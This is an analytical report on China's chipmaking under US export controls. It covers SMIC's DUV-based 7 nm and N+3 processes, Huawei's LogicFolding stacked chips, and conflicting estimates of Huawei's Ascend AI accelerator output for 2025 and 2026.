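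This explanation is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can attribute any Chinese success to a leak or a delay. YMTC is a partial test. From December 2022 it faced a blanket American ban, much stricter than anything SMIC had faced. It suffered at first, but according to press reports in 2023 it was restarting advanced production with subsidies, American machines it already owned, Dutch and Japanese equipment, and better Chinese tools. Closing every American loophole in 2020 would probably have slowed SMIC, but without Dutch and Japanese cooperation it would not have stopped the company from buying equipment.

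In December 2025 Allen compared chips with solar cells and electric cars, two industries in which the United States had applied no such controls. Naura is a leading Chinese maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips, but China dominates only in solar equipment. Allen attributes this mainly to chip tools being far more complex. In electric cars, Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and worked closely with local suppliers. By late 2024 more than 95 percent of the parts in its Shanghai cars were local, and the same suppliers also supplied Tesla's Chinese competitors.

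These cases count against the stronger version of the backfire argument, in which China builds its own industry because America refuses to sell. Foreign companies sold freely in both industries, and China built its own anyway, partly with their help. But these industries differ from chips in too many other ways to show what would have happened to chips without controls. Allen does not claim that controls would have stopped China's rise in solar cells or cars, and he thinks chip controls have "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies at different times.

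His distinction fits the Mate 60 if the controls on chips are considered separately from those on machines. Losing access to TSMC left Huawei without leading phones for three years, and then made it SMIC's most demanding customer. The restrictions on DUV-era equipment came after SMIC had most of what it needed for 7 nm, but the Dutch government never let an EUV machine go to China. Allen believes that with EUV machines Chinese chipmakers might by now be at or near parity with the world's leaders, and that without them SMIC "has been stuck at the 7 nanometer (nm) technology node for years".

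## SMIC's attempts to go beyond 7 nm without EUV machines

After the Mate 60 Pro came out, some forecasters expected a 5 nm phone chip from SMIC within about a year, and others expected a long stall at 7 nm. James, an analyst at TechInsights, made the technical case for further progress in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* in September 2023. He wrote that multipatterning on DUV machines could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially to 3 nm. He expected lower yields and higher costs, but thought China could ignore the profit motive if it wanted the chips for national security. He gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored against any particular year.

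### The 5 nm chips that turned out to be 7 nm

According to a 2024 rumour, Huawei's next flagship phone, the Mate 70, would contain a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9100. *Huawei’s new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (Savov and Wu, 2024) reported that when TechInsights took the phone apart that December, it found a Kirin 9020, which SMIC had made with N+2, the same 7 nm process as the Mate 60's chip. Huawei had rearranged the circuits and enlarged the die to improve performance, but a TechInsights analyst said the chip would still be slower, use more power and have a lower yield than a 2019 design made with TSMC's EUV version of 7 nm.

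Savov and Wu also repeated a November 2024 Bloomberg News forecast that Huawei was unlikely to move past 7 nm until at least 2026, because SMIC was struggling with poor yield and reliability on its existing process.

The 5 nm rumour came back in May 2025 with Huawei's MateBook Fold laptop and its Kirin X90 processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the processor was still made with N+2, and added that SMIC's "5nm (N+3) process node remains elusive". TechInsights was then using "N+3" to mean a 5 nm process that no outsider had examined.

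N+3 appeared at the end of 2025, in the Kirin 9030 processor of the Mate 80 Pro Max. After measuring the chip, TechInsights stopped calling the process 5 nm. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology that is "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

The rumour of a 5 nm phone in 2024 was therefore wrong however 5 nm is defined. The Bloomberg forecast was right if N+3 is a 7 nm process, but it missed by a few weeks if N+3 counts as 5 nm.

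### How a DUV machine makes lines finer than it can print

The smallest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2\,k_1\,\lambda}{NA}$$

Here p is the pitch, the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide an angle of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's methods and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum pitch of about 71 nm. Factories usually stay nearer 80 nm. The standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, which gives a minimum of about 20 nm.

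Parts of the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of about 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out from cross-sections how SMIC probably made them. The method is a form of multipatterning in which the machine prints one coarse pattern and the factory multiplies the lines chemically. For the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current, the steps are roughly these:

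1. The DUV machine prints parallel ridges of a temporary material 128 nm apart.
2. The factory coats the wafer with a thin film, which covers the tops and sides of the ridges.
3. An etching step removes the film from all flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the ridges.
4. Another step dissolves the ridges. Each leaves behind two thin walls of film, so there are now twice as many lines, 64 nm apart.
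5. The factory transfers this pattern to a layer below and repeats the process, which brings the spacing down to 32 nm.
6. Further masks remove the pieces of line that the design does not need, because the method produces only long parallel lines.

One round of this is called self-aligned double patterning, and two rounds are called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC also used quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wiring, at a pitch of 32.5 nm, and double patterning for the two layers above it, at 38 and 40 nm. TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only double patterning for its fine wiring.

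The extra round adds deposition and etching steps, each of which takes machine time and can introduce defects. The factory also needs more masks and must align each of them with what is already on the wafer. Small errors in the thickness of the film cause errors in the width of the lines. In the Kirin 9030, the narrow wires of the lowest layer alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to the two rounds of film.

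### Is N+3 a 5 nm process?

Ahmad and Wagner measured density with a standard industry formula that gives a 60 percent weight to the size of a simple logic gate and 40 percent to that of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. For comparison, they took apart a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a late refinement of its 7 nm process. They also estimated the density SMIC could reach with two further processes, which they call N+4 and N+5. The figure for TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, comes from Epoch AI.

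| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Measured by Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Measured by Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | Their estimate; about equal to TSMC's N5 |
| SMIC N+5 | 163.6 | Their estimate |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than N6, the last of TSMC's 7 nm family, and about 18 percent less dense than N5, TSMC's first 5 nm process. N+3 therefore belongs with N6 in density, and a forecast that SMIC would reach 5 nm by 2025 was wrong by that measure.

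People still disagree about whether to call SMIC's N+3 process 5 nm or 7 nm, partly because they are comparing different properties. TechInsights' first analysis described how small N+3's features were. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* concluded from that analysis that N+3 was most comparable to improved 7 nm processes such as TSMC's N7. A week after the first analysis, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology".

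The finest wires make N+3 look more advanced than 5 nm. Their pitch is 32.5 nm, about 10 percent tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, made on its 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner report this comparison and warn that it is cherry-picked. The wires in that layer only connect transistors inside a single cell. How tightly a designer can pack a whole processor also depends on the layers above, and Intel can use looser wires at the front of the chip because it has moved the power supply to the back.

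SMIC also increased density without printing finer lines. It uses only two fins per transistor, which saves space but weakens the current. It places electrical contacts directly above the transistor's gate, which TSMC's N6 does not do, and it leaves only a narrow gap between neighbouring cells. Compared with N+2, which came a little over two years earlier, the cells are 9.5 percent shorter and the gates 9.5 percent closer together, so about 22 percent more cells fit in the same area.

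SMIC's progress looks less impressive in speed and power consumption than in density. Ahmad and Wagner judge the Kirin 9030 Pro's performance to be level with that of Android flagships three years older. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20 percent faster on integer arithmetic. Part of that difference comes from Apple's core designs rather than SMIC's process, but Apple also uses denser processes that run at lower voltages.

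According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. Forecasts that count only SMIC's factories could therefore underestimate China's capacity and overestimate what sanctions on SMIC alone will achieve.

### Why a phone chip says little about an accelerator

When Huawei sells a phone with a new SMIC chip, commentators often infer that AI accelerators on the same process will follow. The size of the die makes this inference unsafe. If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without any is

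$$Y = e^{-D_0 A}$$

where A is the area of the die and D₀ is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, which has a die of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70 percent of these dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70)/137, or about 0.0026 per square millimetre. An 800 mm² die on the same process would have a yield of e^(−0.0026 × 800), or about 12 percent.

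The 70 percent is only an assumption, since neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. The same formula shows how much depends on it:

| Yield of a 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |

A phone maker could accept the yield in any of the three rows. When the yield of a phone die falls from 90 percent to 50 percent, each working die costs 80 percent more. The same increase in defect density multiplies the cost of a working 800 mm² die by about 30. Good phone sales therefore don't show whether the process could make large accelerators at a reasonable price.

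The formula also explains why designers split a large chip into smaller dies. At Epoch's assumed defect density, a factory would use about 6,400 mm² of wafer for each working 800 mm² die. Two working 400 mm² dies provide the same silicon area but would use about 2,300 mm². TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) identifies combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes. The saving is smaller in practice, because joining the dies adds a step at which the whole package can fail.

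The simple formula underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies undamaged than random scatter would. An accelerator also contains many identical cores, so its maker can disable a faulty one and still sell the chip. Even with both corrections, a phone chip's yield is a poor substitute for a measurement of the accelerator's own yield.

### SMIC's next processes and a Chinese EUV machine

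SMIC can probably make denser chips than N+3 with DUV machines, but each step is harder. For N+4, Ahmad and Wagner assume that SMIC removes one of the five wiring tracks that run through each cell and moves the gates from 57 to 54 nm apart. The third-lowest layer of wiring would then have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. The second-lowest layer would probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC gave up some flexibility in its designs. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did and to cost more.

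Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to use N+4, which it estimates will increase density by about 20 percent. Its density figure for N+4 is almost identical to Ahmad and Wagner's, but Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for several other estimates, so the two figures may not be independent. If N+4 first appears in 2028, SMIC will match the density of TSMC's N5 eight years after Huawei sold phones with N5 chips. Huawei's delay at 7 nm was five years.

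N+5 would need a different kind of change, and Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. This would free space on the front and let some of the finest wires be slightly coarser. Even then, they estimate that N+5 would reach only 164 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P. On this evidence, the 3 nm process that James thought possible in 2023 looks a long way off, though he gave no date for it.

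With EUV machines, SMIC could print many of these layers in a single exposure. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need many years to develop such a machine. He knows the difficulties well, but he also runs the only company that supplies EUV machines and has an interest in the task looking hard. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier in the year with the help of former ASML engineers. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was reportedly 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

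Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese EUV lithography machines probably won't be available until after 2030. This can be true even if the project in Shenzhen meets its target. A machine that produces EUV light still needs mirrors accurate enough to project a sharp pattern, and one that prints a few working chips may be too slow or unreliable for a factory. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production. China is copying a design that is known to work, so its delay may be shorter. A forecast of "a Chinese EUV machine" by some year is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these stages it refers to, because they could be several years apart.

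### LogicFolding

Huawei's own plan relies more on stacking dies than on printing finer features. In May 2026 it presented a design approach it calls tau scaling, which aims to shorten the time data takes to move through a chip. The name comes from the Greek letter engineers use for a time delay. The main technique, LogicFolding, divides the processor between two dies and bonds them face to face.

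The bond has to be very dense for this to work. The solder bumps that connect the memory dies in an HBM stack are too large and too far apart to carry the signals inside a processor core. LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on the two dies join directly. According to TrendForce (2026), Huawei's paper gives a total of about 50 million connections spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, of which 10 to 15 percent carry signals. A signal that once crossed the die on a long wire can now pass to the other layer. Huawei reports that this shortened typical wiring in a core by 20 percent, and some of the paths that limit the core's speed by up to 70 percent.

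The first chip to use the technique is the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei introduced it on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2 (TechNode, 2026). It was the first new Kirin Huawei had presented at a flagship launch in six years. When Huawei released the Mate 60 in 2023, it did not disclose who made the processor, and outsiders had to find out. The Mate 90 series followed the Mate XT 2 on 1 October. Only the top model, the Mate 90 Pro Max, has the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026). The cheapest has a Kirin 9030.

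Geekerwan, a Chinese video channel that tests electronics, had a laboratory slice the new chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes two dies joined by a copper bond. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits, and the lower one holds caches (small, fast memories) and the chip's external connections. Geekerwan attributes the upper die to the N+3 process and the lower one to the older N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. In the fastest core, the caches lie directly beneath the circuits that read from them, and other large blocks are also split between the layers. This supports Huawei's claim that it has done more than add a layer of memory to an ordinary processor.

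Stacking also takes up space on the lower die. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical channels carrying power and signals through it, and these channels and the clearance around them take up about 8 percent of its usable area. Each die measures about 121 mm², according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *華為麒麟9050 Pro拆開後被發現「此事」…分析機構稱是工程挑戰*. The same report suggests that packaging yields may still be low because stacking two dies is complex. Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which would be consistent with low yields, but phone makers often reserve a new processor for the top model anyway.

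Huawei's figures for the density gain from LogicFolding do not agree. In its paper, density rises 54 percent, from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the 2026 chip. At the Mate 90 launch, Huawei again gave 238 million but put the increase at 28 percent, according to *КМГ*, a version of a Chinese state media report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That implies 186 million for the older chip. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million for that chip's process, using the standard formula.

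Accounts of the energy saving vary too. Epoch AI says Huawei claimed a 41 percent reduction in power, while TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* calls it a 41 percent improvement in power efficiency. Using 41 percent less power for the same work would improve efficiency by 69 percent rather than 41 percent.

Huawei has set a target of 400 million transistors per square millimetre for 2031, which it says is equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. The comparison is uneven because Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers above each square millimetre, while the usual figures for TSMC and Intel count a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner convert the target to 295 million using the standard formula. They get 460 million when they apply Huawei's method to the MI450X, a 2026 AMD accelerator that stacks one TSMC die on another. If the target is a forecast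 that Huawei will catch up with the leading manufacturers in 2031, that forecast rests on comparing Huawei's future stacked chips with other companies' single-layer chips.

The target is ambitious but not absurd as a forecast of density alone. Huawei expects 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, so density would have to rise by 37 percent in a single year. Ahmad and Wagner think this implies a third layer, some use of EUV machines or a much denser DUV process. Their own estimates suggest the denser DUV process could be enough. On the standard formula, two full layers of N+4 would hold 276 million transistors per square millimetre, just short of Huawei's target when converted to that formula, and two of N+5 would hold 327 million. Huawei could therefore reach its target without a Chinese EUV machine, but only if SMIC has N+5 in production and Huawei can use almost the whole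 area of both layers.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its accelerators until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and draw perhaps 10 watts. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Low yield is another obstacle. Epoch AI considers machines that bond entire wafers the most important equipment for LogicFolding. A factory that bonds wafers before cutting them cannot choose which dies to pair, so a good die may end up on a bad one. If 70 percent of phone dies are good, about half the pairs would work (0.70 × 0.70). If 12 percent of 800 mm² dies are good, fewer than 2 percent of pairs would work, before counting any failures in bonding.

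Export controls restrict chip stacking less than finer lithography. Epoch AI lists the machines that align and bond wafers as uncontrolled, and the Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its memory chips. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond individual dies, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. However, the controls cover the American and Japanese machines that fill the vertical channels with copper. Epoch expects those restrictions to matter most if Huawei tries to stack three or more layers.

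## How many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He expected Huawei to deliver most or all of those chips inside China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was answering lawmakers worried that China was gaining ground in advanced chips. He also warned them against taking "a false sense of security" from the number, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

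Kessler's forecast is easier to score than most official statements about Chinese chips because he named a product, a year and a maximum. Other estimates were about four times as high. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, forecast 805,000 Ascend units for the year, up from 507,000 in 2024. It called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

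Later that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), which carries the report, adds that Huawei would raise output across the Ascend line to as many as 1.6 million dies. In 2026, Epoch AI put Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 units. The market research firm IDC put its shipments that year at about 812,000 chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

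| Source | Date | Quantity measured | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | "Production capacity" for 2025 | At most 200,000 | Commerce Department assessment, working unpublished |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascend units, 2025 | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | Model of dies, memory and yields |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 910C units, 2025 | About 300,000 | Unnamed people |
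| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 910C units, 2026 | About 600,000 | Huawei's plans, from unnamed people |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Dies for all Ascend chips | Up to 1 million in 2025, up to 1.6 million in 2026 | The same, including dies in stock |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | April 2026 | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | About 812,000 | Market data |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend units made in 2025 | 800,000 | Estimate |

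All of these totals are estimates, because Huawei publishes no audited count of the accelerators it makes or ships. IDC's total is the most useful check on the others because IDC counts shipments, while SemiAnalysis worked mainly from the supply of parts. The IDC and SemiAnalysis totals differ by less than 1 percent. Epoch's total of 800,000 is a weaker check because Epoch takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

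Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025, according to later IDC data reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). By the end of June, the month Kessler testified, Huawei had thus shipped at least 50% more chips than his maximum for the whole year. Neither news report breaks down Huawei's total by model, so it may include some weaker chips.

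### From dies to accelerators

Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 chips for 2025 is closer to SemiAnalysis's 805,000 than it appears. Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C, while SemiAnalysis's also includes the older 910B, which has one compute die instead of two.

According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and it was reserving about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Those 300,000 accelerators would use 600,000 dies. If Huawei had a million dies for the year, the other 400,000 could have gone into 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 accelerators before any losses in assembly. That is only 13 percent below SemiAnalysis's total.

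The estimates roughly agree on how many accelerators Huawei made in 2025, but they disagree more about the 910C's share, which could be anywhere from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. SemiAnalysis's 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 other units would contain about 1.46 million dies, nearly 50 percent more than Bloomberg's upper limit. If IDC's total of 812,000 is right and only 300,000 of those were 910Cs, Huawei would have needed about 1.1 million dies, close to Bloomberg's figure. Epoch's estimate of 610,000 910Cs is closer to SemiAnalysis's, but it covers late 2024 as well as 2025.

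Huawei has given one relevant figure. In September 2026 it said customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes", systems that link many processors closely together (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). If each has 384 processors, like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That is a minimum for all production up to then, including most of 2026, so it is compatible with both accounts of 2025 production.

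Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for 2026 also counts dies. Huawei was aiming to make 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a successor with four dies each, for a total of 700,000 accelerators. Bloomberg's sources also said that the die totals for both years included dies Huawei already had in stock.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Much of that stock came from TSMC. Huawei got around the American ban of 2020 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo ordered a chip from TSMC that closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had once made for Huawei openly. In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a 910B die made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Earlier reports had said SMIC made the 910B. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, TSMC stopped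 supplying Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei.

In March 2025, Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave the first widely used estimate of how many dies Huawei had obtained. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to the passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis later put the number at more than 2.9 million.

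Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. At $10,000 a wafer, the price Allen assumed for 7 nm phone chips, that would buy 50,000 wafers. CSIS estimates that about 80 dies of the 910B's size fit on a wafer, so 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million. The estimate of 2 million working dies would require a yield of 50 percent, and the estimate of 2.9 million would require 73 percent. TSMC had long experience at 7 nm and could plausibly have achieved either yield, so the amount Huawei spent doesn't show which estimate is better.

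The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* points out that two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, citing the same CSIS paper, gives a figure of about 750,000, which implies that about a quarter of the packages fail in assembly. Epoch assumes a fifth fail.

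These dies were still turning up in Huawei's best accelerator a year after TSMC stopped shipping them. In October 2025 TechInsights announced that it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs contained them. But the finding means that Huawei's output in 2025 depended on both what SMIC could produce and a failure of enforcement in 2024. The American government has since introduced a "foundry due diligence rule" to prevent similar cases, and TSMC faces a possible fine of $1 billion, according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem*.

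### Could Kessler have meant SMIC's output alone?

Kessler's number could still be right if he was counting only the accelerators Huawei could make from SMIC's wafers, without the dies from TSMC. He didn't say so, and his remark about deliveries suggests he meant finished chips from any source. The SMIC-only reading can still be tested against the other estimates.

The table below shows how many dies Huawei needed, calculated from SemiAnalysis's unit totals. The calculation assumes that every unit made in 2024 was a single-die 910B (SemiAnalysis says most were) and that a fifth of packages failed in assembly.

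| Millions of dies | If TSMC supplied 2.0 million | If TSMC supplied 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for 507,000 units in 2024 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Needed for 805,000 units in 2025 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Minimum from SMIC over both years | 0.46 | None, with 0.44 left over |

To ship 800,000 accelerators in 2025, Huawei would have needed about 460,000 dies from SMIC if it had 2 million from TSMC, and none if it had 2.9 million. After losses, 460,000 dies would make roughly 180,000 910Cs, which is just under Kessler's limit. Huawei could therefore have shipped 800,000 accelerators even if SMIC contributed no more than that limit.

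This calculation gives the minimum number of dies that SMIC must have supplied. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to last up to nine more months. If Huawei still had some at the end of the year, SMIC had supplied that many more. SMIC may also have made dies that Huawei could not use yet, because limited memory supply restricted how many accelerators Huawei could finish.

SemiAnalysis thought this was happening on a large scale. It estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025 with enough memory. In the same article, it credits SMIC with a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs that year. That is more than the total from all sources, so those numbers may be counts of dies. Even so, 1.5 million dies would be enough for 600,000 910Cs after losses, which is three times Kessler's limit.

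The answer depends on SMIC's yield and how many wafers it allocated to Ascend. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the roughly 80 dies on a SMIC wafer were fully functional, according to the text of the paper posted on SemiWiki. Huawei needs 500,000 working dies to make 200,000 910Cs, allowing for losses in assembly. At 16 per wafer, SMIC would have to process about 31,000 wafers a year, or 2,600 a month. If SMIC allocated more wafers than that to Ascend in 2025, or if its yield was much better than 20 percent, Kessler's figure was too low even for SMIC alone.

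Teardowns could provide an answer without SMIC's help. If SMIC's dies went into at most 200,000 of about 805,000 accelerators, around three-quarters of the Ascends made in 2025 must contain TSMC dies. Someone would have to open a representative sample from many customers and different months of production. They would also need an inventory of Huawei's unused dies at the end of the year, because a teardown can't detect a die still in a warehouse. The Commerce Department's own calculations would be the simplest evidence, because they would show what it had counted.

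Another possible origin for Kessler's 200,000 is the number of 910Cs that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell them in 2025. Nothing shows that the Commerce Department used that figure. If it did, Kessler applied a total for one model and one group of buyers to the whole Ascend line. As he worded it, the forecast was too low by a factor of about four, unless IDC and SemiAnalysis are both badly wrong.

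### SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies

SemiAnalysis also made the larger claim that SMIC's manufacturing would soon no longer limit Ascend production. It estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. The number of Ascend dies also depends on the share of wafers used for Huawei's accelerators, the number of dies per wafer and the yield.

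At CSIS's figure of 16 working dies per wafer, making a million dies a year would take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 12 percent of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. If the yield doubled to 40 percent, 6 percent of capacity would be enough. This is why SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a share "as low as single digit percentages". SemiAnalysis also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". It should have said millions per year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies even if every one works.

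SMIC had been giving Ascend a small share of its capacity because phone processors had better yields and so made more commercial sense. SemiAnalysis thought this could change quickly. Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their processors made at TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer phone chips without causing a phone shortage in China. Huawei was also equipping its own factories, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024.

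Other reports suggest that SMIC started with much less capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting level of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025. At that level, a million dies a year at 20 percent yield would take about a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity, and Huawei's phone chips and other Chinese designers such as Cambricon would compete for the rest.

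Even with enough wafers, Huawei could still make too few accelerators. Bloomberg's sources said in September 2025 that yields were still underwhelming, and that 910Cs were in short supply partly because joining two dies in one package was difficult.

The 950PR is a better test of the claim about SMIC, because it probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, the component that SemiAnalysis expected to be the bottleneck. If SMIC had plenty of capacity, Huawei should have been able to make many 950PRs. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists that the total supply on the market was "not very big" and that he hoped the companies in Huawei's supply chain would expand faster (Huawei, 2026).

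SMIC makes the 950PR's dies with N+3, a newer process than the one it uses for the 910C, so spare capacity on the older process may not help it make 950PRs. Huawei's reported target of 750,000 950PRs for 2026 would require about 1.9 million working dies, allowing for assembly losses. About 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At the 35 percent yield implied by Epoch's assumed defect rate, SMIC would need around 3,200 wafers a month on N+3. At 13 percent, the pessimistic case, it would need about 8,600. Both figures are well below SemiAnalysis's estimate of total advanced capacity, but SMIC has not disclosed how much of that capacity can run N+3.

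Improvements at the factory also take a long time to reach customers. JP Morgan estimates that about eight months pass between the start of work on a wafer at SMIC and a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 would therefore generally not become accelerators until 2027. SemiAnalysis was probably right that wafers were not the main limit on the 910C, for which Huawei also had TSMC's dies, but its claim looks more doubtful for the 950PR.

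### Forecasts for 2026

SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. It wrote that Huawei could not make even a million accelerators without foreign high-bandwidth memory, and its central estimate was about 300,000. Bloomberg's sources described a plan for 700,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, and Epoch AI's median estimate of production is also 1.5 million.

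| Chip | Units in Epoch's estimate for 2026 | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported production target |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stock of foreign memory |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Expected supply of Chinese memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Estimated supply of smuggled memory |

A single median understates the uncertainty in the total. Any shortfall in 950PR production would reduce the total by the same amount. Epoch calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly speculative" because it infers the quantity from unusual rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The estimate also affects the 910C count, because Epoch assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory for some of its 2025 production, which saved enough of its legal stock for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

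Every chip in Epoch's mix has two compute dies, so Huawei would need at least 3 million dies, compared with 1.6 million in the plan Bloomberg reported. But the dies in the 950 series are about 40 percent smaller than the 910C's, so Epoch's estimate requires only about a third more silicon by area than the earlier plan, if that plan's four-die chip used dies the size of the 910C's.

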